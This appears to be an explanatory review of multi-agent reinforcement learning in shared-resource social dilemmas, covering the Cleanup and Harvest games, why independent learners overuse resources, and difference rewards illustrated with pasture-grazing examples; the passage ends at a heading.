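# Cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning when agents estimate their impact on a shared environment

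## Shared-resource games and the agents that learn them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When agents share a resource, each one keeps everything it takes, but the damage from taking too much falls mostly on the others. Groups of agents that learn this way often ruin the resource they all depend on.

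Some researchers try to fix this by giving agents a contribution signal, a number that measures how much one agent's actions changed a shared outcome, such as the group's result, the other agents' rewards or the state of the environment. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) introduced EMuReL, the best-known method to use the term "environmental impact". In EMuReL, each agent estimates the impact of every other agent, but not its own. Much of the testing uses two small grid games about picking apples.

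### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting (serving itself at the group's expense), yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. In traffic, for example, each driver saves time by taking the shortest road, but when every driver takes it, the road jams and everyone arrives late.

The smallest model of this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with two players and one choice each. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who each maximize their own score get 1 point each instead of 3.

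The formal definition covers more than this one game. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection (3 against 1), than cooperating with a defector (3 against 0), and than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (3 against an average of 2). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed, where exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it, or fear, where defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives.

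Shared-resource dilemmas come in two kinds. The first kind involves a common-pool resource, usually illustrated by a fishery, which is open to all and which each user's consumption depletes. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the stock, the fish in the sea, from the flow, the new fish that the stock produces. Boats that catch only the new fish can keep fishing indefinitely, but the size of the flow depends on the stock, so overfishing in one season reduces every later catch, even for boats that held back.

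A public good is a benefit open to all that exists only if some agents give something up to provide it. An irrigation canal, for example, silts up unless the farmers along it dig it out, but a farmer who stays at home on digging day gets the same water as the rest. Learning to cooperate on a canal therefore means learning to do unpaid work, which is rather different from learning to hold back in a fishery.

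### Why cooperation belongs to a policy

Managing a fishery involves many decisions over time, not a single choice between "cooperate" and "defect", so researchers model such problems as Markov games. At each time step the environment is in some state, which can include where the agents and apples are and how dirty the river is. Each agent observes all or part of that state and picks an action. The agents' actions, together with some element of chance, determine the next state and each agent's reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on anything earlier.

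An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action for anything the agent might observe. The agent learns by changing its policy to raise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

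In such a game, no single move is cooperative or selfish by itself. A step to the left may be towards a river that needs cleaning or towards the last apple on a tree. Before 2017, most work on social dilemmas used one-choice games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperativeness is a property of whole policies. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other, and an agent hit twice is temporarily removed from play. Since a single shot is little evidence of whether a policy is cooperative, they measured how often each policy fired. They classed low rates as cooperative and high rates as defecting, and accepted that some policies would fall in between.

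They then let agents learn peaceful policies where apples were plentiful and aggressive ones where apples were scarce. They matched the policies against each other and entered the average returns in a two-by-two table. If the table meets the conditions for a social dilemma, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma.

The payoff table doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Leibo and colleagues ran the same analysis on Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more by catching prey together than alone. Both games can produce the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The extra capacity probably helped them learn the harder skill in each game, which was hitting a moving rival (defection) in Gathering and hunting as a pair (cooperation) in Wolfpack.

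### Cleanup and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gave the two standard test games their present form. Both run on a grid for 1,000 time steps per episode. The original experiments used five agents, each of which saw the 15 by 15 squares around it. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

Cleanup is a public good. Apples grow in a field, and a river some distance away collects waste. The more waste in the river, the slower the apples grow, and above a certain level none grow at all. Each episode begins just past that level, so no agent can earn anything until some agent goes to the river and cleans. Cleaning earns nothing. It also has a hidden price, since, as *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points out, an agent cannot harvest while it cleans. In the supplement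 Hughes and colleagues give the rates: at each step waste appears with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the river. (The supplement also prints a formula in which apples grow faster as waste rises. It contradicts the main text and looks like a slip.)

In Harvest, the apples are a common-pool resource. They grow back by themselves, and there is no river. An apple is more likely to reappear on an empty spot when more apples remain within two squares of it. The waiting times below are calculated from these probabilities, assuming the neighbouring apples stay where they are.

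| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |

Taking an apple from a dense patch therefore does the group very little harm, but taking the last one destroys the patch for the rest of the episode.

In both games, agents also have a fining beam. A hit lowers the user's score by 1 and the target's by 50, while a miss changes neither score. Each hit therefore lowers the group's total by 51, a large loss equal to the value of 51 apples. Harvest is based on an older game by Perolat and colleagues, which had a time-out beam instead. That beam removed the target from play for 25 steps and did not directly change anyone's score.

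Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) reimplemented these and other games to run faster in *SocialJax*, and checked that Cleanup and Harvest are both dilemmas. They varied the numbers of cooperating and defecting agents and plotted the average return of each type in a Schelling diagram. In their Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, but once enough agents clean, an agent does better by staying in the field, so the motive to defect is greed. In the open version of Harvest, the motive is fear, because one defector severely cuts what everyone else earns by eating the last apple of patch after patch, and an agent that keeps holding back only leaves apples for the defector.

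The games are still in use. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps the rewards of +1, −1 and −50. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, rebuilt both games with hidden rules to test language models as players. Details vary between versions, so their raw scores are not comparable. In Gallego's (2026) version of Cleanup, from *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and the beam that penalizes a rival also removes that rival from play for 25 steps.

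### Independent learners and shaped rewards

The simplest agent for these games is an independent learner, which learns from its own observations and reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It does not reason about what the others are learning, so it experiences their learning only as changes in the environment. Independent learners overuse the shared resource because their rewards do not reflect the harm they cause to others.

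A3C and PPO are two common algorithms for training agents in these games. Both train an "actor", which holds the policy, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward to expect from a given state. Actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more likely. A3C, from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), speeds up training by running many copies of each agent in separate copies of the game (24 in the experiments of Hughes and colleagues) and learning from all of them. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), keeps each update small by removing the incentive to move an action's probability far from its previous value.

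Neither algorithm fixes what the reward should be, and that is where most of the methods for promoting cooperation step in. They split the reward into two parts. Extrinsic reward comes from the game: apples and fines. Intrinsic reward is an extra term that the agent computes internally. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi write the shaped reward, the one the agent actually learns from, as a weighted sum:

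r = αe + βi

Here e is the extrinsic reward, i is the intrinsic reward, and α and β are constants the experimenter chooses. When α is 1 and β is 0, the agent is an independent learner. Hughes and colleagues, for example, used inequity aversion as the intrinsic reward, which penalises an agent for earning less or more than others. Suppose an agent already ahead of its neighbours eats an apple and incurs a penalty of 0.3. If α and β are both 1, the agent learns from a reward of 0.7, although the game records a reward of 1.

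Experimenters train agents on the shaped reward but score the group on extrinsic reward alone, because otherwise a method could look good merely by giving its agents large bonuses.

### Measuring how the group did

The main score is the collective return, the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode. Some papers divide it by the number of time steps, so 3.2 in a 1,000-step episode means a total of 3,200.

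Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality familiar from income statistics. With N agents and Rᵢ for the return of agent i, it is

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The numerator adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents, and the denominator scales that sum by the total return. If five agents earn 100 each, equality is 1. If one earns 500 and the rest nothing, it is 0.2. Fines and cleaning costs can make some returns negative, and equality can then be negative too, which makes it hard to interpret. Equality also doesn't measure how well the agents are doing. One of the automatic methods that Gallego tested produced a group in which every agent cleaned and none ate, with an equality of 1.00 and a negative collective return.

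The third measure is the worst-off agent's return, the lowest of the Rᵢ. It is useful because equality can be high even when one agent earns nothing. Suppose four of five agents earn 125 each and the fifth, who does all the cleaning, earns 0. The collective return is 500, the same as if each had earned 100, and equality is still 0.8, but the worst-off return is 0 instead of 100.

Gallego's results include a real example of this. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program to control all ten agents in Cleanup, and a second AI system repeatedly revised the model's instructions and tools. When the second system optimized for the highest collective return, the group earned 3.20 per step. When it optimized for the return of the worst-off agent, the group earned almost the same, 3.16, but the worst-off agent's return was 290 instead of −211, and equality was 0.98 instead of 0.55. Programs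 written under the first goal had fixed roles, with some agents always cleaning, while those written under the second rotated the cleaning.

These results are limited because a single program ran all ten agents, so they were not independent learners with interests of their own. The figure of −211 also partly reflects the charge of 1 for cleaning. Under the original rules, a full-time cleaner would end near zero unless fined. With another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, fairness did reduce the collective return, from 3.12 to 2.57.

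The same division of labour appears among reinforcement-learning agents. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), four agents trained on the collective reward in Cleanup, and one came to monopolize the apples while another mostly cleaned. It also appeared among language models when Guo, Fang and colleagues put five different ones on one team in their version of Cleanup. The team picked more apples than almost any team of a single model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did much of the cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

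A good collective return can also come from something other than restraint. In Perolat and colleagues' game, collective return collapsed as the agents became efficient harvesters, then climbed back to slightly above its starting level. It recovered because the agents learned to knock each other out with the time-out beam, not because they learned to leave apples on the trees. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the agents' policies were much less sustainable.

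Fines can have the opposite effect, making collective return understate how well a group looks after its trees. When Hughes and colleagues gave agents in Harvest an aversion to earning less than others, those agents fined the over-harvesters and the apples lasted, but the fines offset a large part of the gain in collective return.

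## Why agents that learn alone overuse a shared resource

Agents that learn independently overuse shared resources for three reasons. First, they have an incentive to do so because the harm to others doesn't reduce their own reward. Second, the harm often comes long after the action that caused it, so an agent has trouble connecting the two (the credit assignment problem). Third, cooperation sometimes increases rewards only if several agents try it at once, which rarely happens by chance during exploration.

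These problems need different remedies. A better forecast can help an agent that hasn't learned that it is ruining its own future harvest, but not an agent that benefits from depleting the resource.

### Twenty herders and one pasture

The incentive problem is easiest to see in a game with no delay. *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which twenty agents share a pasture, and each chooses how many animals to graze, from none to six. The pasture can feed 80 animals without damage, and up to that number each animal gains $1,000 in value. For each animal over 80, every animal on the pasture gains $15 less, whoever owns it. In the simplest version, each agent chooses once and gets its profit immediately.

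Suppose every agent grazes four animals, which fills the pasture exactly, and then one agent adds a fifth. Each of the 81 animals now gains $985. The agent's profit rises from $4,000 to $4,925, an increase of $925. The other nineteen agents own 76 animals, each of which gains $15 less, so together they lose $1,140 and the group is $215 worse off.

A single owner of all 80 animals would not add another, because the new animal would bring in $985 but lower the total value of the other 80 by $1,200. The agent in the game gets the same $985 but bears only $60 of that cost, the loss on its own four animals. The other 95% of the cost is an externality, an effect on others that the agent's own reward does not include.

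Adding animals keeps paying as the pasture gets worse:

| Animals per agent | Gain per animal | Profit per agent | Group total | One agent's gain from adding another | Loss to the other 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $80,000 | $925 | $1,140 |
| 5 | $700 | $3,500 | $70,000 | $610 | $1,425 |
| 6 | $400 | $2,400 | $48,000 | at the limit | |

A sixth animal adds the least to an agent's profit when all the others already have six, but even then it adds $325. So an agent that maximizes its own profit grazes six animals whatever the others do, and when every agent does this, the total falls from $80,000 to $48,000. When Mannion and colleagues had agents learn the one-choice game from their own profits, the total ended at about $51,600, which is less than agents produced by choosing at random.

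The agents immediately saw the full consequences of their choices for themselves, and they correctly learned that keeping more animals raised their own profit. More training or better predictions would only have brought them closer to $48,000.

### Harm that comes late

In Harvest, an agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets its reward immediately, while the loss is spread over the rest of the episode, and discounting makes that loss look even smaller.

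The agent also has to discover that there is a loss. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* describes learning to link short-term actions to long-term consequences as error-prone for both animals and algorithms. Other agents make this link harder to learn. If an agent spares an apple and a neighbour eats it, the patch dies anyway, and the agent gets no evidence that sparing apples works.

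A test with a single agent helps separate the problem of credit from the problem of incentive. Perolat and colleagues put one learner on a small map, where an agent moving at random would sometimes eat every apple and stop all regrowth. The learner's returns rose steadily, and it came close to the best possible harvesting route. It still had to learn about delayed harm, but all of that harm fell on itself. So the delay alone did not cause overuse, at least on a small map with no other agents.

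The two problems are harder to tell apart in the language-model players that Guo and colleagues tested. In their version of Cleanup, cleaning became concentrated in fewer agents from one trial to the next with nearly every model. They suggest a credit problem, in which agents may overlook how much the team's cleaning contributed because they see only their own apple rewards. But one agent's notes read "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." That agent seems to have understood where its apples came from and to have been free-riding.

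In one version of Harvest, no model kept the orchard alive for a full trial. The open-source and GPT models stripped it early every time and did not improve with experience.

### Cooperation that needs company

The exploration problem can arise even when nobody can gain by exploiting a cooperator. The standard example is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector gets 2. If both hunters cooperate, one who defects drops from 4 to 2, so neither wants to stop. But if both defect, a hunter who tries cooperating alone drops from 1 to 0.

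Suppose two agents have each learned to defect but still pick a random action 10% of the time. Each then cooperates in 5% of rounds, and both cooperate in only one round in 400. On average, cooperating earns an agent 0.2 and defecting earns it 1.05. Cooperating would earn more if the partner cooperated more than a third of the time, but neither agent has a reason to start cooperating that often while the other mostly defects.

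Random noise in agents' estimates can move them from defection to cooperation. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents updated their estimates from batches of sampled rounds. Smaller batches gave noisier estimates, and agents that began as defectors switched to cooperation sooner. With large batches, they kept defecting.

Some games pose both an exploration problem and an incentive problem. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses one called Escape Room, in which each agent chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent loses 1 point each time it pulls. If at least half the agents pull in the same step, the door opens and everyone standing at it gets 10 points. With five agents, the highest possible total is 17, with three at the lever and two at the door. Agents trained with plain PPO never learned to pull.

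This probably starts as an incentive problem rather than a coordination failure. If all five agents choose at random, three or more pull the lever in about one step in five, so untrained agents should see the door open fairly often. They stop pulling because each pull lowers the puller's reward by 1, while only the agents at the door gain from it. Once each agent pulls just 5% of the time, the door opens in roughly one step in 860, so agents rarely see it open and exploration becomes a problem too.

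### Do independent learners always defect?

Mohamed and colleagues write that independent deep reinforcement learners fail to cooperate in these games. Perolat and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in the best-known experiment on the question, where groups of agents trained on an open map went through three phases.

For about the first 900 episodes, a phase called naivety, agents wandered and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's return was close to its peak. The agents gained nothing obvious from the time-out beam and mostly stopped using it.

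The agents had become good at finding dense patches, and they picked the apples faster than they could regrow. By about halfway through an episode, no apples were left and none could grow back. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when its members moved at random. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports the same pattern in selfish agents, which exhausted the supply earlier in each episode as they got better at collecting apples.

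At about episode 1,500, agents entered a phase that Perolat and colleagues call maturity, in which the time-out beam drove the full recovery. Agents first used the beam to knock out rivals when apples were scarce, and gradually began doing so when apples were plentiful too. *Gossip Agents* (2026) likewise attributes sustainability in Harvest to excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

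Perolat and colleagues then tested exclusion directly by giving the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It collected more apples than the other agents, which generally exhausted the rest of the map. This fits the single-learner result that an agent can learn restraint when it will be the one to eat the apples it spares.

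Exclusion also made the agents' rewards less equal. On maps where each walled region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. When one region was also more fertile than the others, the other agents never caught up. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

The beam also created a new dilemma. Late in training, an agent earned more by using it, whatever the others did, yet the group earned most when seven agents did not use it.

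Whether a group recovers also depends on the learning algorithm. Perolat and colleagues used DQN, which estimates the value of each action and learns from a store of past experience. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the collapse and recovery with DQN. With PPO and the same rewards, the group collapsed and never recovered, even after prolonged training and under various settings. Caftory and colleagues suggest this is because PPO learns only from its current behaviour, so once every agent is greedy, nearly all its experience comes from depleted orchards. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

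Independent learners don't always defect. They can learn restraint when they have a resource to themselves, and groups of them can sometimes recover from a collapse. But the recovery in this experiment is weak evidence of cooperation, since it relied on agents removing each other from the game.

### Information is not reward

An agent can use an estimate of its impact as information, which helps it predict what will happen but doesn't change the reward it maximizes. It can also use the estimate as reward, which does change what it maximizes.

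Suppose an agent in the pasture example learns that its fifth animal will cost the neighbours $1,140. If its reward is still its own profit, the animal is worth $925 to it, so it adds the animal. If the $1,140 is subtracted from its reward, the animal brings a loss of $215, so it stops at four. Information can help with credit assignment, but an incentive problem this strong needs a change in the reward or the rules of the game.

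*Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo, 2023) tested the effect of information almost on its own. Two self-interested agents shared a map with a single patch of apples. There were fewer apples per agent than in earlier versions of the game, and they regrew more slowly. Each agent earned a reward for every apple it ate and could use a beam to remove the other temporarily.

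Some pairs learned with DreamerV2, which builds a world model, a learned simulation of how the environment changes. It compresses what the agent sees into a compact internal state and predicts how that state will develop. Other pairs used PPO or R2D2 (a relative of DQN with memory), neither of which has a world model. All pairs trained for 2,000 episodes without a cooperation bonus.

The DreamerV2 agents collected more apples per head than the PPO and R2D2 agents, which kept exhausting the patch. Ríos and colleagues show the returns as curves and don't give figures for the gap. When one apple was left, the DreamerV2 agents waited for more to grow. Their models predicted more apples in the future when more remained at the start, and an agent needs that link to see why it should spare the last apple.

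This is good evidence that better prediction can help with the credit problem, but much weaker evidence that it can help with the incentive problem, because with only two agents, each can expect to eat a large share of the apples it spares. A herder in the pasture, by contrast, bears 5% of the damage from its fifth animal.

The improvement could also have other explanations. DreamerV2 differs from PPO and R2D2 in more than its world model, and Ríos and colleagues did not test a version without that model. The agents also learned to attack each other, and their models predicted these attacks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from agents keeping each other away from the resource, as in Perolat and colleagues' experiment. A run without the beam used for attacks would have helped to settle this.

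### When self-interest is enough

Recent mathematical work shows, for small games, whether the damage an agent can foresee to its own future is large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) analysed two agents that share an environment with a prosperous state and a degraded one. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse at each step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per step, and the chance of recovery is only 1% per step. The outcome depended on the discount factor, which sets how much weight agents give to later rewards. Below 0.7 both agents always learned to defect, and above 0.85 both always learned to cooperate. Between those values, the outcome depended on how cooperative the agents were at the start.

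Whether the agents cooperated also depended on their history. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83, but they kept cooperating until it was lowered to 0.7. These results come from equations that treat each agent as having a perfect model of its current environment, so they don't cover the credit problem.

Geng and colleagues derive the condition for a similar game. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other player a benefit, which is b₁ when the environment is productive and a smaller amount, b₂, when it is degraded. Any defection degrades the environment at the next step, and a round of mutual cooperation restores it. If the game lasts one round, defecting is always better. If it continues, an agent that defects once saves c now but receives b₂ instead of b₁ at the next step. Cooperating in both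 states is therefore stable when

γ(b₁ − b₂) > c

In their simulations, b₁ was 5, b₂ was 2 and c was 1, so any discount factor above one third was enough. Agents that began as defectors learned to cooperate, with no change to their rewards and no information about each other's past behaviour.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. Geng and colleagues also studied a public good in which the chance of degradation equals the fraction of members who defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. One defector adds a third to the chance of degradation in a group of three, but only a twentieth in a group of twenty. With the values in their simulations, the formula allows stable cooperation in groups of up to four. In a larger group, each agent's own effect on the environment is too small for self-interest to sustain cooperation.

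Agents may not learn to cooperate even where cooperation is stable. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which any defection sends both players to a state with no rewards for 20 steps on average. The agents received a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random. With a small bonus, only about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation. With a moderate bonus, all of them did, because agents no longer became locked into defecting. Too large a bonus undermined cooperation because it also weakened the preference for cooperating.

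More exploration does not always help, though. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cooperation fell steadily as exploration rose, and that harsher payoffs worsened the decline. These agents shared a single policy, so the result may not apply to independent learners.

How quickly the resource reacts to overuse also affects whether agents learn to cooperate. In the simulations of *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026), a resource that reacted quickly was gone before cooperation could spread, and the agents kept defecting. When the resource reacted slowly enough, cooperation had time to grow, and the resource recovered with it. The credit problem alone would lead us to expect the opposite, because fast damage should be easier to trace to its cause.

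## Paying each agent for its contribution to the group result

One way to stop herders from overgrazing is to reward each one for what it adds to the group's result instead of for its own profit. This is the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z stands for the agents' situation and actions, G(z) is the group's result, and z₋ᵢ is z without agent i's contribution. G(z₋ᵢ) is a counterfactual, an outcome that never happened, so the designer has to calculate or estimate it.

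The idea goes back to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who called it the "wonderful life utility" in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). The name recalls the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like without him.

### Two properties

Wolpert and Tumer wanted a reward that an agent can raise only by helping the group. Their difference reward, D, is the group reward, G, minus a counterfactual term that does not depend on agent i's own action. When the agent changes its action, that term stays the same, so D changes by exactly as much as G.

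In the pasture game, suppose each of the twenty agents grazes four animals, for a total of $80,000. Without one agent, the total would be $76,000, so that agent's difference reward is $4,000. If it adds a fifth animal, the group's total falls by $215, and the agent's difference reward falls by the same amount, to $3,785.

The simplest way to get this property is to give every agent the group's total as its reward. But that total depends on what all the agents do. Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) point out in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* that an agent can then earn a reward for a bad action because the others happened to act well.

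Second, the difference reward contains less of this noise. Suppose the pasture is exactly full and one herder removes an animal. The total drops by $1,000, so under a group reward all twenty agents earn $1,000 less, even though nineteen of them changed nothing. Under the difference reward, those nineteen still get $4,000 each, because the missing animal lowers both terms equally. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, an early paper on the method, describes the subtraction as removing the noise of other agents' activity and leaving the signal of the agent's own effect.

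The difference reward still contains some noise from other agents' actions. If the other nineteen herders all go from four animals to five, the difference reward of an agent that keeps four falls from $4,000 to −$2,840, because its animals now eat grass that the others' animals need. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, it is usually impossible to give every agent a reward that both tracks the group's result and is entirely free of other agents' influence.

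### Choosing the counterfactual

"Without agent i" can mean that the designer removes the agent, gives it a fixed default action, or supposes that it repeated its previous action. The table below shows the calculation for each case, using an agent that grazes four animals on a full pasture and considers adding a fifth. The default action, grazing two animals, is an arbitrary example.

| Counterfactual | Group total in that case | D for keeping four | D for grazing five |
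|---|---|---|---|
| Agent removed | $76,000 | $4,000 | $3,785 |
| Default action (two animals) | $78,000 | $2,000 | $1,785 |
| Previous action (four animals) | $80,000 | $0 | −$215 |

The fifth animal costs the agent $215 in every row. The choice of default raises or lowers the reward without changing which action is best, and *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that this holds for any fixed default. The choice does affect how noisy the reward is. The same paper proposes comparing the agent's action with the average of the actions it might have taken, which gives a less noisy signal than a single default but is harder to compute.

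When the default is to repeat the previous action, it changes as the agent's actions change. An agent that keeps six animals gets a difference reward of zero at every step, however badly overgrazed the pasture is. It is penalised once, when it adds the animals, and rewarded once, when it removes them. If the other agents' behaviour stays the same, a discount factor below 1 still makes it best to remove the animals early, because a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. With no discounting, the agent could overgraze until the last step without reducing its total reward.

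Removing the agent causes a different problem when the resource's current state depends on past actions. Suppose an agent in Harvest stripped a patch ten steps ago, and the designer removes it from the current step only. The patch is dead with or without the agent, so the damage cancels out when one group result is subtracted from the other. To count the damage, the designer would have to replay the game from before the patch died.

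In the pasture, the gain per animal depends only on how many animals are grazing at that step, so overgrazing does not reduce later gains. Experiments in this environment therefore test whether a reward fixes the incentive problem, but not whether it helps with delayed harm.

### Twenty agents on one pasture

Mannion and colleagues trained herder agents on three rewards: their own profit, the group's total, and the difference reward. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates an entry after each action. Each agent saw only how many of its own animals were on the pasture.

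The agents chose once per episode in one version of the game and twelve times in the other. Each of the twelve choices was worth a twelfth as much money, so the totals are comparable. Mannion and colleagues trained the agents for 20,000 episodes and repeated the training 50 times. They used each agent's previous action as the counterfactual. In the one-step game, this amounts to removing the agent, because every agent began with no animals on the pasture.

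The totals below are averages over the last 2,000 episodes.

| Reward | One step | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Group's total | $79,367 | $78,657 |
| Difference reward | $78,821 | $79,207 |
| Random choices | $59,925 | $59,762 |
| Own profit | $51,617 | $49,282 |
| Everyone grazes six | $48,000 | $48,000 |

Agents rewarded with either the group's total or the difference reward came within 2% of the optimum. The group reward did better in the one-step game and the difference reward did better in the twelve-step game, but both gaps were very small, though statistically significant. In the twelve-step game, the difference reward raised the group's total by $29,925 compared with rewarding each agent with its own profit, and the group reward achieved all but $550 of that gain.

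So nearly all of the gain came from changing the agents' goal, which a designer can do without estimating anyone's contribution. The estimate made learning faster. In both versions, agents with the difference reward reached a high total sooner.

Agents trained on the group's total or on the difference reward no longer learn to maximize their own profit, so these results do not show selfish agents learning to cooperate. Mannion and colleagues included both rewards mainly as an upper bound on what self-interested agents might achieve with help.

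### A hundred herds and nine pastures

Their second experiment gives the estimate much more to do. A hundred agents, each with one herd, share nine pastures in a three-by-three grid. The herds start in four of the pastures, 25 in each, and each agent makes one move: stay, or go to a neighbouring pasture. A pasture with x herds is worth

x · e^(−x/4)

A pasture's value peaks at four herds and falls towards zero as more arrive. The nine pastures have room for only 36 of the 100 herds, so some crowding is unavoidable. The best arrangement puts four herds in each of eight pastures and the other 68 in the ninth, which becomes worthless. The total value is then 11.77, compared with 6.22 when the herds are spread evenly.

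| Reward | Total value |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 11.77 |
| Difference reward | 9.68 |
| Group's total | 7.23 |
| Random moves | 6.95 |
| Own reward | 6.26 |

"Own reward" here means the value of the whole pasture where the herd is grazing, not the herd's share of it. The figures are averages over 50 runs, taken from the last 1,000 of 10,000 episodes.

The formula shows why own reward did so badly. A pasture with 68 herds is worth almost nothing and one with 11 is worth 0.70, so an agent does better by leaving the crowded pasture for a less crowded one. When all agents do this, they spread out evenly, and the result of 6.26 is almost exactly what an even spread gives.

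The difference reward has the opposite effect. In a pasture with 11 herds, each herd's contribution is −0.12, because ten herds would be worth more in total than eleven. In the ninth pasture, which has 68 herds, adding or removing one changes almost nothing, so each herd's contribution is practically zero. Because this is higher than −0.12, the surplus herds gather in the pasture that is already ruined. This greatly benefits the group's total, but the 68 herds do very badly. A difference reward accounts for how the group's result is divided among the agents only if the designer's measure of that result does.

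The group reward has the same optimum as the difference reward, but a hundred agents could hardly learn from it and finished only slightly above random moves. The difference reward gained 3.42 points over own reward, and changing the goal accounted for 0.97 of those points, or 28%. With twenty agents on one pasture, changing the goal had accounted for nearly all of the gain.

The number of agents is probably part of the reason, since one agent's effect on the total is harder to detect among a hundred. But the games also differ in that every agent can do the same thing on the single pasture, whereas here the agents have to take different roles. A number that is the same for everyone gives them little help in working out who should do what.

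Results from a similar game support the ranking but not every detail. In the beach game, 100 tourists choose among six stretches of beach with room for six people each, and the value formula has the same form. Malialis and colleagues found that the difference reward beat both own and group reward but never reached the optimum. It also did worse than every version of their own method, which groups the stretches and penalizes tourists on an overcrowded stretch according to how full its whole group is. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) used the same setting but did not reproduce that last result, finding instead that the difference reward did as well as the best versions of the grouping method. Those versions also depended on groups that are easiest to choose if the best arrangement is already known.

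Rewarding each agent for its own results can work as well as the difference reward, or better. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) had four agents spread out over a grid to observe four points of interest. Each agent's own reward was the quality of its own observations. Own reward did as well as the difference reward on a 10 by 10 grid and significantly better on a 100 by 100 grid. The agents rarely got in each other's way, so pursuing their own reward did the group little harm, and that reward gave them the clearest signal. Estimating each agent's contribution helps most when pursuing own reward would hurt the group and the group is so large that a shared reward barely reflects what any one agent does.

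### Potential-based shaping

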